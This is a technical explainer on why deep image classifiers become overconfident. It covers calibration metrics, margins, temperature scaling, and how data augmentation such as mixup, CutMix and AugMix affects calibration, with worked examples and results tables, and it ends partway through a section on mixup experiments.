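# Why data augmentation can reduce overconfidence in deep networks: model capacity, overfitting and miscalibration

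## What calibration, capacity and data augmentation mean

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its training examples, such as cropped, mirrored or recoloured photographs. Researchers mostly use it to raise accuracy, but it often also makes neural networks that classify images less overconfident. An overconfident network gives its predictions probabilities that are too high. For example, perhaps only 85% of the predictions to which it gives a 95% probability are correct.

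One proposed explanation has three steps. Large networks are flexible enough to fit patterns that hold only in their training data. Fitting those patterns makes them overconfident. Augmentation disturbs the patterns, so the networks stop relying on them and become less confident. Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022) proposed roughly this explanation as a hypothesis in *NoisyMix*, and suggested that their own augmentation method works by "washing out" over-specific features. The first two steps are older. Wang's (2023) survey, *Calibration in Deep Learning*, treats excess parameters, overfitting and overconfidence as tightly linked. Much of the evidence for the link goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, in which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that wider and deeper networks were worse calibrated, but said they could not claim causality.

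### Confidence and calibration

For each input, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ scores, or logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence, $\hat{p} = \max_k p_k$. This confidence depends only on the differences between the class scores. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98.

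Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Writing $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class and $y$ for the true one, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence are right. If fewer are right, the classifier is overconfident at that level, and if more are right, it is underconfident. A classifier can be overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong. A well-calibrated classifier is not necessarily useful. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the degenerate case of a classifier that attaches the same confidence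 to every prediction, equal to its overall accuracy. This classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which predictions to trust.

Confidence varies continuously, so few predictions share exactly the same value, and the definition can't be checked directly. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, with the share of correct predictions, $\text{acc}(B_m)$. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may affect only a few predictions.

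The expected calibration error (ECE) brings the sizes back in. For $n$ predictions in $M$ bins it is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|.$$

Some of the work on augmentation uses a close relative, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, estimate as

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl( \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr)^2}.$$

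Squaring makes large gaps count for more. Take 1,000 predictions. The network makes 600 of them at a confidence of 0.95, and 85% of those are correct; it makes the other 400 at 0.70, and 65% of those are correct. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$$

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.10^2 + 0.4 \times 0.05^2} = \sqrt{0.007} \approx 0.084.$$

This network is overconfident in both bins, but ECE and RMS error don't show this because they don't depend on the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy. If we swap confidence and accuracy, the 600 predictions have confidence 0.85 and are right 95% of the time, and the 400 have confidence 0.65 and are right 70% of the time. The network is now underconfident in both bins, but its ECE and RMS error are the same. To identify overconfidence, we also need the sign, which we can get from a reliability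 diagram or by comparing average confidence (0.85 in the original example) with overall accuracy (0.77).

Binned estimates are also biased, as Wang discusses under evaluation metrics. Wide bins can hide miscalibration, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel. Suppose the 400 predictions at 0.70 had been right 75% of the time. The ECE over two bins would still be 0.08, but a single bin holding all 1,000 predictions would have a gap of only 0.04. With small bins, even a perfectly calibrated network would have some measured error by chance. Hendrycks and colleagues put 100 predictions in each bin. If the true accuracy in such a bin is 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of four percentage points. Guo and colleagues instead divide the confidence range into 15 equal intervals. Calibration errors from studies that bin differently are not strictly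 comparable, and small differences between methods deserve some suspicion.

### How training can push confidence too high

The usual way to train a classifier is to minimise the negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called cross-entropy. Averaged over $n$ examples it is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i),$$

where $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class $y_i$ of input $x_i$. The loss is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as it approaches zero.

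On paper, minimising this loss ought to produce a calibrated network. Suppose that inputs of some kind belong to class $k$ with true probability $q_k$, as when a blurred photograph shows a dog in 80% of cases and a cat in the rest. The expected loss on such inputs is

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k + \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $p$ lies from $q$. It is never negative and is zero only when $p = q$, so the network minimizes its average loss by reporting the true probabilities. For the blurred photograph, giving "dog" a probability of 0.80 results in an average loss of 0.50 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.59 for a probability of 0.60 and 0.93 for 0.99. A network that reports true probabilities for every input is calibrated.

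The argument holds only with unlimited data, a network able to represent the true probabilities, and training that finds them. Real training sets are finite, and each photograph typically appears with one label, which puts all the probability on one class. The loss on that photograph keeps falling as the network's predicted probability for that label approaches one. The network can learn from the training set that one in five such photographs shows a cat only if there are enough similar photographs and it treats them alike.

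Whether it treats them alike depends on its capacity, which is the range of functions it can fit. Experimenters vary capacity by changing a network's width (the number of units or filters in each layer) and depth (the number of layers). Modern networks have high capacity. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing 80% of the training labels at random. By the end of training, the network's predictions matched more than 99% of the labels it was trained on, including the random ones. No general rule predicts a random label, so the network must have memorised them. Its error on correctly labelled test photographs was 73.9%, up from 36.5% at the best point earlier in training.

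That is overfitting, which means fitting the training data in ways that don't carry over to new data. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error, here about 73 percentage points. With correct labels, overfitting is far milder and may not affect the error rate at all. Guo and colleagues describe how it can affect the probabilities instead. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In the two-class case, doubling the winning class's lead from 2 to 4 cuts the loss on a correctly classified example from 0.13 to 0.02. On a misclassified example, the same doubling raises the loss from 2.1 to 4.0. But a network with enough capacity has hardly any misclassified training examples left, so it almost never incurs this higher loss during training. A smaller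 network, which still makes mistakes on its training data, does. This is the best reason to expect the middle step of the chain to hold, and it requires no assumptions about which features the network has learned.

Regularisation refers to changes to training that reduce overfitting, though they often worsen the fit to the training data. Standard examples are weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Augmentation is also a form of regularisation, because a photograph is harder to memorise when the network is trained on a different version of it each time.

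There is also a way to correct confidence without touching the training. Temperature scaling divides all the scores of a finished network by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{p} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature scaling uses the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data. A temperature of 2 reduces a lead of 4 back to 2, which lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.88. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so neither does accuracy. Guo and colleagues found this one-number correction surprisingly hard to beat. It also takes seconds and requires no retraining, so anyone who recommends augmentation purely for calibration has to explain why temperature scaling isn't enough.

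Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out data resemble the data on which people will use the network. A difference between training data and test data is called a distribution shift. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a network that is trained on photographs of dogs and then receives drawings of them. Milder shifts also increase error. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a rise in the error of standard classifiers from 22% on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, to 64% on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion to the ImageNet test photographs. They note that overconfidence also gets much worse under shift.

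Shift matters to the proposed explanation because "overfitting to the training data" can mean two things. A network may memorise individual examples, which makes it perform worse on any new photograph. Or it may rely on source-specific features, patterns that predict the label throughout the training dataset but fail elsewhere. If every cow in a dataset stands on grass, grass predicts "cow" as well on the held-out test photographs as on the training ones. The generalisation gap therefore can't reveal this reliance, and detecting it requires data from another source. The washing-out idea concerns source-specific features, while the argument from training loss concerns fitting individual examples.

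### Augmentation that keeps the label

Augmentation could lower confidence by reducing overfitting, softening the training labels, or changing the features the network learns. Augmentation methods differ in which of these they can do.

The older family of methods alters an image and keeps its label. Random crops, horizontal flips and small colour changes are so standard that most "unaugmented" baselines include some of them. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) describes the purpose as teaching a network invariances, so that it still recognises a mirrored cat as a cat. The right invariances depend on the data. Flipping helps on CIFAR-10 but not on handwritten digits. These methods all assume that the altered image still belongs to its original class, but a strong alteration can make that false. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues show a colour change that makes a bird look like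 another species.

AutoAugment searches for an augmentation policy instead of relying on manual choice. A policy consists of five sub-policies, each of which applies two operations in order, and each operation has its own probability and strength. One sub-policy for house-number images shears the picture horizontally with probability 0.9 at strength 7 out of 10, then inverts its colours with probability 0.8. With 16 operations, 10 strengths and 11 probability levels, there are about $2.9 \times 10^{32}$ possible policies. A controller network proposes policies, and a small classifier trains with each one. The controller's reward is only the classifier's accuracy on held-out data, so any benefit to calibration is a by-product. The search samples about 15,000 policies per dataset, and it took an estimated 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10.

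*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) showed that most of that machinery was unnecessary. It picks $N$ operations uniformly at random from a list of 14 and applies them all at one shared strength $M$. Trying a handful of values for each of these two settings is enough to match or beat the searched policies. The simpler method also let Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues measure how much distortion suits a network of a given size. They trained Wide-ResNets, image classifiers whose width is easy to adjust, at seven widths on CIFAR-10, and the strength that gave the best accuracy rose steadily with width. This would be expected if larger networks overfit more and need more regularisation. But the best strength also rose with the size of the training set, even though overfitting should be less of a danger with more data. They tentatively suggest that heavy distortion obscures the signal in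 a small dataset. Both results concern accuracy, and neither measures confidence. *TrivialAugment* (2021) simplifies the method further and needs no tuning.

AugMix, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, has robustness to shift as its aim. It sends copies of an image through three chains of one to three random operations, averages the three results with random weights, and then blends that average with the original image, again in a random proportion. Long chains of operations soon make an image unrecognisable, and the blending keeps it close to the original while preserving variety. Despite the name, AugMix never mixes two different photographs, so the label stays as it was. It does come with an addition to the loss. For the original image and two augmented versions, the network produces three sets of probabilities, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and training minimises

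$$-\log p_{0,y} + \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \sum_{i=0}^{2} \text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p}), \qquad \bar{p} = \tfrac{1}{3}(p_0 + p_1 + p_2),$$

where $p_{0,y}$ is the probability of the true class on the original image, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. The term is zero when the network gives the same answer to all three versions and grows as the answers diverge. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a Wide-ResNet's error fell from 26.9% to 13.1% with the blended images alone, and to 11.2% with the extra term. The extra term acts directly on the predicted probabilities, so a calibration result for AugMix as a whole is not a result for augmentation alone.

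Crops, flips, AutoAugment and RandAugment leave the training target at 100% for one class. Softer labels therefore don't explain any reduction in overconfidence from these methods, unless the distortion is so strong that images of different classes become hard to tell apart.

### Augmentation that mixes labels

The newer family blends two training examples and blends their labels to match. In mixup, Zhang and colleagues draw two examples at random, $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$, with each label written as a list of zeros and a single one, and train on

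$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1 - \lambda) y_j.$$

Suppose the first image is a dog, the second is a cat, and $\lambda = 0.7$. A pixel with brightness 0.9 in the dog image and 0.4 in the cat image gets brightness $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75$. The mixed image looks like a dog with a faint cat laid over it, and its label is 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat. A label like this, which spreads probability over several classes, is called a soft label. The loss on this image is lowest, at 0.61, when the network predicts 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat. If it predicts 0.99 dog and 0.01 cat, the loss is 1.39, although the same prediction would give a low loss on an ordinary training image of a dog.

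The mixing proportion $\lambda$ is drawn at random from a Beta distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1, with both parameters set to $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, $\lambda$ is almost always close to 0 or 1, and mixup becomes ordinary training. At $\alpha = 0.2$, about two-thirds of the draws lie within 0.1 of either end, so most images are barely mixed. At $\alpha = 1$, every proportion is equally likely, and the larger of the two shares averages 0.75. Values above 1 concentrate the draws around an even blend. Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they got their gains with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4 and found that large values led to underfitting.

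Mixup can clearly regularise a network. In the experiment with 80% random labels, the same 18-layer network trained with strong mixup ($\alpha = 32$) failed to fit 85% of the corrupted labels, and its final test error was 30.9%, compared with 73.9% without mixup. Larger networks also gained more accuracy from mixup than smaller ones in a training run of fixed length. But mixup also softens labels, and the two effects are hard to separate. Mixing only images of the same class, which leaves the labels hard, did not bring the same gains in accuracy. This may be because soft labels account for much of the benefit, or just because pairs from one class offer less variety.

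CutMix, from Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, pastes instead of blending. It cuts a rectangle out of one image and fills the hole with the same region of another:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathbf{M} \odot x_A + (\mathbf{1} - \mathbf{M}) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1 - \lambda) y_B.$$

The mask $\mathbf{M}$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The rectangle's sides are $\sqrt{1 - \lambda}$ times those of the image, so it covers a fraction $1 - \lambda$ of the area. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and an image 224 pixels square, a patch about 142 pixels square from the cat image replaces part of the dog image, and the label becomes 0.6 dog, 0.4 cat. Yun and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ throughout. Cutout, an earlier label-preserving method, blanks out a patch, which forces the network to use more than an object's most informative part. Yun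 and colleagues wanted to keep this benefit without wasting the pixels under the patch.

For each batch of training images, *Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) picks a network layer at random, runs two sets of images up to that layer, blends their internal representations with the mixup formula, and continues to the output with the blended label. If the only eligible layer is the input, the method is ordinary mixup. Manifold Mixup is the only label-mixing method here that works directly on learned features. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the spread of representations within a single class, excluding the direction in which they varied most, was 79 with ordinary training, 67 with mixup and 41 with Manifold Mixup. Tighter clusters leave more room between classes where the network can give low-confidence answers, but the remaining features may be just as specific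 to the dataset they came from.

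## Wider and deeper networks are found more overconfident (2017)

A 2005 study found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues, who cite that result, compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a modern 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet had a much lower test error than LeNet (27.8% compared with 44.9%) but a higher ECE (16.5% compared with 4.9%). Its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's was close to its accuracy. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) notes that a 32-layer Wide ResNet was similarly overconfident, with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%.

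On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, with an ECE of 4.6% for the ResNet and 3.0% for LeNet. The two networks also differ in many ways besides size, so this comparison can't show that size is responsible.

### Width, depth and regularisation

Guo and colleagues varied the depth and width of ResNets separately on CIFAR-100. The networks of different depths all had 64 filters per layer, and the networks of different widths all had 14 layers. Expected calibration error (ECE) grew substantially with both depth and width, even though larger networks can have lower test error. The smallest networks were already somewhat miscalibrated.

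Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to keep training stable, also affected calibration. It made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, at both low and high learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step).

More weight decay had the opposite effect, lowering the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet. The ECE kept falling well past the setting that gave the best accuracy and rose slightly only at the strongest settings, perhaps because so much weight decay interferes with training. All of these networks also used data augmentation and batch normalisation, but no other regularisation. Augmentation therefore left a good deal of overconfidence, which weight decay reduced. Guo and colleagues did not repeat the runs without augmentation, so we don't know how much augmentation had already helped.

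"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" says that it "cannot claim causality", and the caution is reasonable. The experiment varied width deliberately, and ECE rose with width. But a wider network also fits its training set more completely and sooner, and may respond differently to the same weight decay. The runs don't show which of these changes raises ECE. They also cover only one type of network on one dataset, and some larger networks from later years are not overconfident.

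The pattern with depth recurs in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024), which examines networks that can give an answer at several intermediate layers, so that easy inputs need less computation. In the larger version of one such network, MSDNet, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 65.1% at the first of eight outputs to 74.9% at the last, and ECE also rose with depth. Outputs of one network share their training data and most of their training procedure, so comparing them involves fewer confounders than comparing LeNet with ResNet. The smaller version of MSDNet was less overconfident than the larger one.

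### Test loss rises while test error falls

The most informative result in Guo and colleagues' paper may be a training curve for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, trained with stochastic depth, a form of regularisation that skips random layers. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the learning rate drops by a factor of ten, and test error and test NLL both fall at once. Test NLL then rises for the rest of training while test error falls further, from 29% to 27%, so the network is overfitting only in its probabilities. A second curve shows that the predicted probabilities become steadily more concentrated on one class, and that the temperature needed to correct them rises throughout training.

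Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tracked its correct and incorrect test predictions separately. Test NLL and ECE both began to rise after epoch 150, when the learning rate first dropped. The NLL of correctly classified test images kept falling, so the whole increase in NLL came from misclassified images, as the network became more confident in both its correct and incorrect predictions.

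A classifier can get better at telling classes apart while its calibration gets worse. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains this by splitting the loss into refinement error and calibration error. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible adjustment of the network's probabilities, so it measures how well the network separates the classes. Calibration error, as defined here, is the rest of the loss. In an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their lowest points at different epochs.

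Temperature scaling gives a rough estimate of how much of a network's NLL comes from badly scaled probabilities, and Guo and colleagues report NLL before and after it. On CIFAR-100, it lowered LeNet's NLL only from 1.664 to 1.656, so nearly all of LeNet's loss came from failing to tell classes apart. It lowered the 110-layer ResNet's NLL from 1.498 to 1.044, so about 30% of that network's loss came from badly scaled probabilities. Before scaling, the ResNet's NLL was only 10% lower than LeNet's, despite its much better accuracy.

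Stopping training earlier can improve calibration but increase test error. When Mukhoti and colleagues kept the version of their network with the best ECE on held-out data, its test ECE improved but its test error was significantly higher. Berta and colleagues recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest held-out loss *after* temperature scaling, which often means training for longer and correcting the confidence at the end.

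### Why fitting the training set raises confidence

The explanation depends on an example's margin, which is the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is positive if the network classifies the example correctly and negative if it doesn't. With two classes, the loss on an example with margin $m$ is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

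Once the network classifies every training example correctly, only larger margins can lower its loss. A simple way to get them is to multiply all the scores by a number greater than one. This leaves the predicted classes unchanged but makes the network more confident in all of them, including its wrong predictions on test images.

Consider a two-class network that classifies all its training examples correctly and 90% of test examples. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every margin has the same size $s$, so that it is $s$ on correct predictions and $-s$ on wrong ones. The network's confidence is then $1/(1 + e^{-s})$ on every input, and its test NLL is

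$$0.9 \log(1 + e^{-s}) + 0.1 \log(1 + e^{s}) = \log(1 + e^{-s}) + 0.1\,s.$$

The first term on the right is the training loss. The second is the loss added by the mistakes, and it grows in proportion to $s$.

| Margin size | Confidence | Training NLL | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| ln 9 ≈ 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
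| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.602 |

Test NLL is lowest at a margin of ln 9, where confidence equals the test accuracy of 90%. Training NLL has no minimum, so training pushes the margins past this point. At a margin of 4, the network is 98% confident but still 90% accurate.

Test NLL can rise even as accuracy improves. If the margins grow from 2 to 4 while test accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, test NLL still rises from 0.327 to 0.338. Guo and colleagues' training curve shows this pattern.

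The same arithmetic suggests why capacity matters. If a smaller network can classify only 95% of its training examples correctly, its training loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s}) + 0.05\,s$, which is lowest at a margin of ln 19 (about 2.9), where confidence is 95%. For a network that gets 99% right, the best margin is about 4.6 and confidence is 99%. At 100%, there is no best margin, and confidence keeps rising as long as training continues. In this simplified setting, confidence settles at the training accuracy, so overconfidence on test data equals the generalisation gap. Real networks have margins of many sizes, but later work on training and test calibration found a similar relationship.

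Linear classifiers compute their scores as weighted sums of the inputs. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when such a classifier can fit the training set perfectly, gradient descent, the basic training method, drives the loss to zero only as the weights and every margin grow without limit. After $t$ steps the weights are roughly proportional to $\log t$ and the loss to $1/t$, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles the weights and cuts the loss about a thousandfold.

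Soudry and colleagues also show that the direction of the weights, which alone determines the predicted classes, slowly approaches the one that separates the classes by the widest gap. Accuracy can therefore keep improving while the growing weights push up the loss on held-out data. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that, in linear classifiers with excess parameters, gradient descent gives calibrated probabilities if it stops early, but at convergence the calibration error stays above some fixed positive amount.

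Mukhoti and colleagues found signs of the same growth in deep networks. They compared ordinary training with focal loss, which multiplies the loss on each example by $(1 - p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. Examples that the network already classifies confidently then count for little, so enlarging their margins reduces the loss less. The ordinary network's final-layer weights began smaller than those of the focal-loss networks but overtook them between epochs 150 and 250, just as the ordinary network was becoming miscalibrated, and ended larger.

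If this mechanism is right, the amount of data should matter as well as the size of the network. *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) points out that scaling up the scores eventually takes confidence on test data to 100% whatever the size of the dataset, while test accuracy is lower when there is less training data. Guo and colleagues' results fit this. Their deepest ResNets, with 152 layers, were far better calibrated than the 110-layer ResNet trained on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images. One had an ECE of 5.5% on ImageNet, with 1.3 million training images, and another had an ECE of 0.4% on a collection of house numbers, with about 600,000. The datasets also differ in difficulty, so this is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that depth by itself causes overconfidence.

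Overconfidence can also arise without excess capacity. Bai and colleagues proved that logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, is overconfident even when it has far more examples than parameters and the data follow a logistic model. With $d$ parameters and $n$ examples, the overconfidence is roughly proportional to $d/n$, so doubling the data roughly halves it. Berta and colleagues' analysis of a similar linear model helps to explain this. The length of the weight vector sets the classifier's confidence, and its alignment with the true weights sets the accuracy. With limited data the alignment is imperfect, and training does not guarantee that the confidence will match the resulting accuracy. Bai and colleagues add that regularisation usually helps if it shortens the weight vector without worsening its direction, and that the best amount for calibration may differ from the best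 amount for accuracy. Guo and colleagues saw such a difference in their weight-decay runs.

The case that overfitting causes overconfidence in deep networks is good but incomplete. In their review of the field in *h-calibration*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) still describe the link as one that researchers have hypothesised or observed, and stress that remedies based on it lack theoretical guarantees.

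### Overfitted probabilities and unmeasured features

The width and depth experiments show that larger networks overfit their probabilities, but they are not evidence that larger networks depend more on source-specific features. Guo and colleagues did not measure which features their networks used, and their test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs. A source-specific feature works about equally well on both, so relying on one would not by itself make confidence differ from accuracy.

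Overconfidence can also grow with width on data without photographic backgrounds or similar cues. *It Is Likely That Your Loss Should be a Likelihood* (2020) describes single-layer networks that predict a number and its likely error on a synthetic dataset. Their calibration error increased as the layer got wider. The paper attributes this to wider networks overfitting the training data and so underestimating their errors.

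Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing its features. Guo and colleagues also tried a separate scaling factor for each class, and the fitted factors came out nearly equal, so the miscalibration was almost entirely a matter of overall scale. This describes the error but doesn't identify its cause, because dividing a network's scores by a suitable number would lower its average confidence on similar data even if it had become too confident by relying on poor features.

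### Margins as a limit on calibration error (2026)

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, turned the connection between margins and calibration into an inequality. For a network with $K$ classes,

$$\text{ECE} \le (K - 1)\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-m}\bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over examples and $m$ is the margin. To prove it, they count a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and take the distance between this outcome and the confidence. ECE can't exceed the average distance, because errors within a bin can only cancel. For each example, the distance is at most $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. Finally, each of the $K - 1$ other classes has at most $e^{-m}$ times the probability of the true class, so $1 - p_y$ is at most $(K - 1)e^{-m}$.

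When the network classifies every training example correctly, the training ECE is one minus the average confidence, and it also has a lower limit of $\mathbb{E}[e^{-m}]/K$. In the two-class example above, margins of 4 give a training ECE of 0.0180, between the limits of 0.0092 and 0.0183. Larger margins bring the training ECE closer to zero.

On test data only the upper limit applies, and it can be far above the actual ECE. When the margins are ln 9, the two-class network is perfectly calibrated on test data, but the limit is 1, the largest value ECE can take. Reducing the margins to ln 3, or about 1.1, brings the limit to its minimum of 0.6, but the network is then 75% confident and 90% accurate, so its ECE rises to 0.15. Although a limit near zero would guarantee good calibration, a high limit does not indicate poor calibration, and lowering it can make calibration worse.

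The problem is general, because each misclassified example has a negative margin and so adds more than 1 to the sum being averaged. The limit must therefore exceed $K - 1$ times the error rate. With ten classes, it is above 1 whenever the error rate is at least one in nine. All of Morosini and colleagues' test results on CIFAR-10 have higher error rates than that, so the inequality rules out nothing for them. They acknowledge that the limit may exceed 1 and do not claim that it is tight.

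Their experiments also compare optimisers, the algorithms that update a network's weights. They began with a small network on CIFAR-10 and tracked its ECE and its sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. On training data, ECE and sharpness rose and fell together under all five optimisers, with average correlations between 0.63 and 0.92. On test data, the correlation was close to 1 for three optimisers but only 0.15 for AdamW, which is widely used, and −0.10 for Muon.

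Muon rescales each update so that it changes the weights by a similar amount in every direction. It brought training ECE almost to zero, but the network remained severely overconfident on test data. Morosini and colleagues attribute both results to unusually large training margins. Both can occur together because a network with near-perfect training accuracy can reach a training ECE of zero only by being almost 100% confident, which is far too confident for test data on which it still makes mistakes.

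Morosini and colleagues then designed a training loss called CalMO, which adds two terms to the usual loss. For each training image, the method searches for a tiny change to the pixels that raises the loss as much as possible. The first term penalises differences between the network's predictions for the original and altered images. It resembles the extra term in AugMix, but uses a worst-case alteration instead of random ones. The second term penalises margins that change quickly as the image changes. They tested CalMO in a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with three runs per setting. SAM, in the last row, is an optimiser that looks for weights around which the loss stays low.

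| Optimiser | Training ECE, usual loss | Test ECE, usual loss | Test ECE, focal loss | Test ECE, CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD (standard gradient descent on small batches) | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.029 | 0.056 |
| AdamW | 0.000 | 0.061 | 0.042 | 0.045 |
| Muon | 0.003 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| SAM | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.089 | 0.017 |

CalMO lowered the average test ECE with all four optimisers, and accuracy rose by between 0.2 and 4.9 percentage points. The improvement was large compared with the variation between runs for Muon, but smaller than that variation for SAM. Focal loss did better than CalMO with SGD and slightly better with AdamW. Muon also no longer stands out in this deeper network, where SGD had a lower training ECE and a higher test ECE than Muon. Morosini and colleagues did not compare CalMO with temperature scaling.

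CalMO also probably does not work by lowering the limit on ECE, since the limit rules out no ECE value at these error rates. Training ECE rose slightly under CalMO, from 0.003 to 0.008 with Muon. Because training accuracy was almost perfect, this rise means that the networks were a little less confident on their training images, as one would expect from ordinary regularisation.

There is no mention of augmentation in the description of these runs, and with the usual loss the networks reached test accuracies of only 75% to 85%. Berta and colleagues' 18-layer ResNet, a larger network trained with random crops, flips and Cutout, reached 95% on the same dataset. CalMO might help less in a network trained on augmented images.

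## Training on augmented data lowers calibration error (2019 onwards)

If networks become overconfident by fitting their training data too closely, augmentation should reduce overconfidence by making the data harder to fit. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On Mixup Training* with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Earlier work on mixup had measured its effect on accuracy but not on calibration.

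### Mixup with and without mixed labels

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained networks of 16 to 101 layers on five image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Mixup generally lowered ECE. They also defined an overconfidence error,

$$\text{OE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \text{conf}(B_m) \cdot \max\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m),\, 0\bigr),$$

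which ignores underconfident bins and gives more weight to gaps at high confidence. The overconfidence error fell steadily as the mixing parameter $\alpha$ rose. ECE was lowest with $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4 and then rose again, because strong mixing made the networks underconfident.

The table gives their results for an 18-layer ResNet. For comparison, it includes label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of each label (here 10%) from the true class to the others and leaves the images unchanged.

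| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No mixup | 95.1% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 96.2% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup, $\alpha = 1$ | 96.0% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing | 95.5% | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | No mixup | 78.3% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 79.6% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup, $\alpha = 1$ | 79.5% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Label smoothing | 79.1% | 6.6% |

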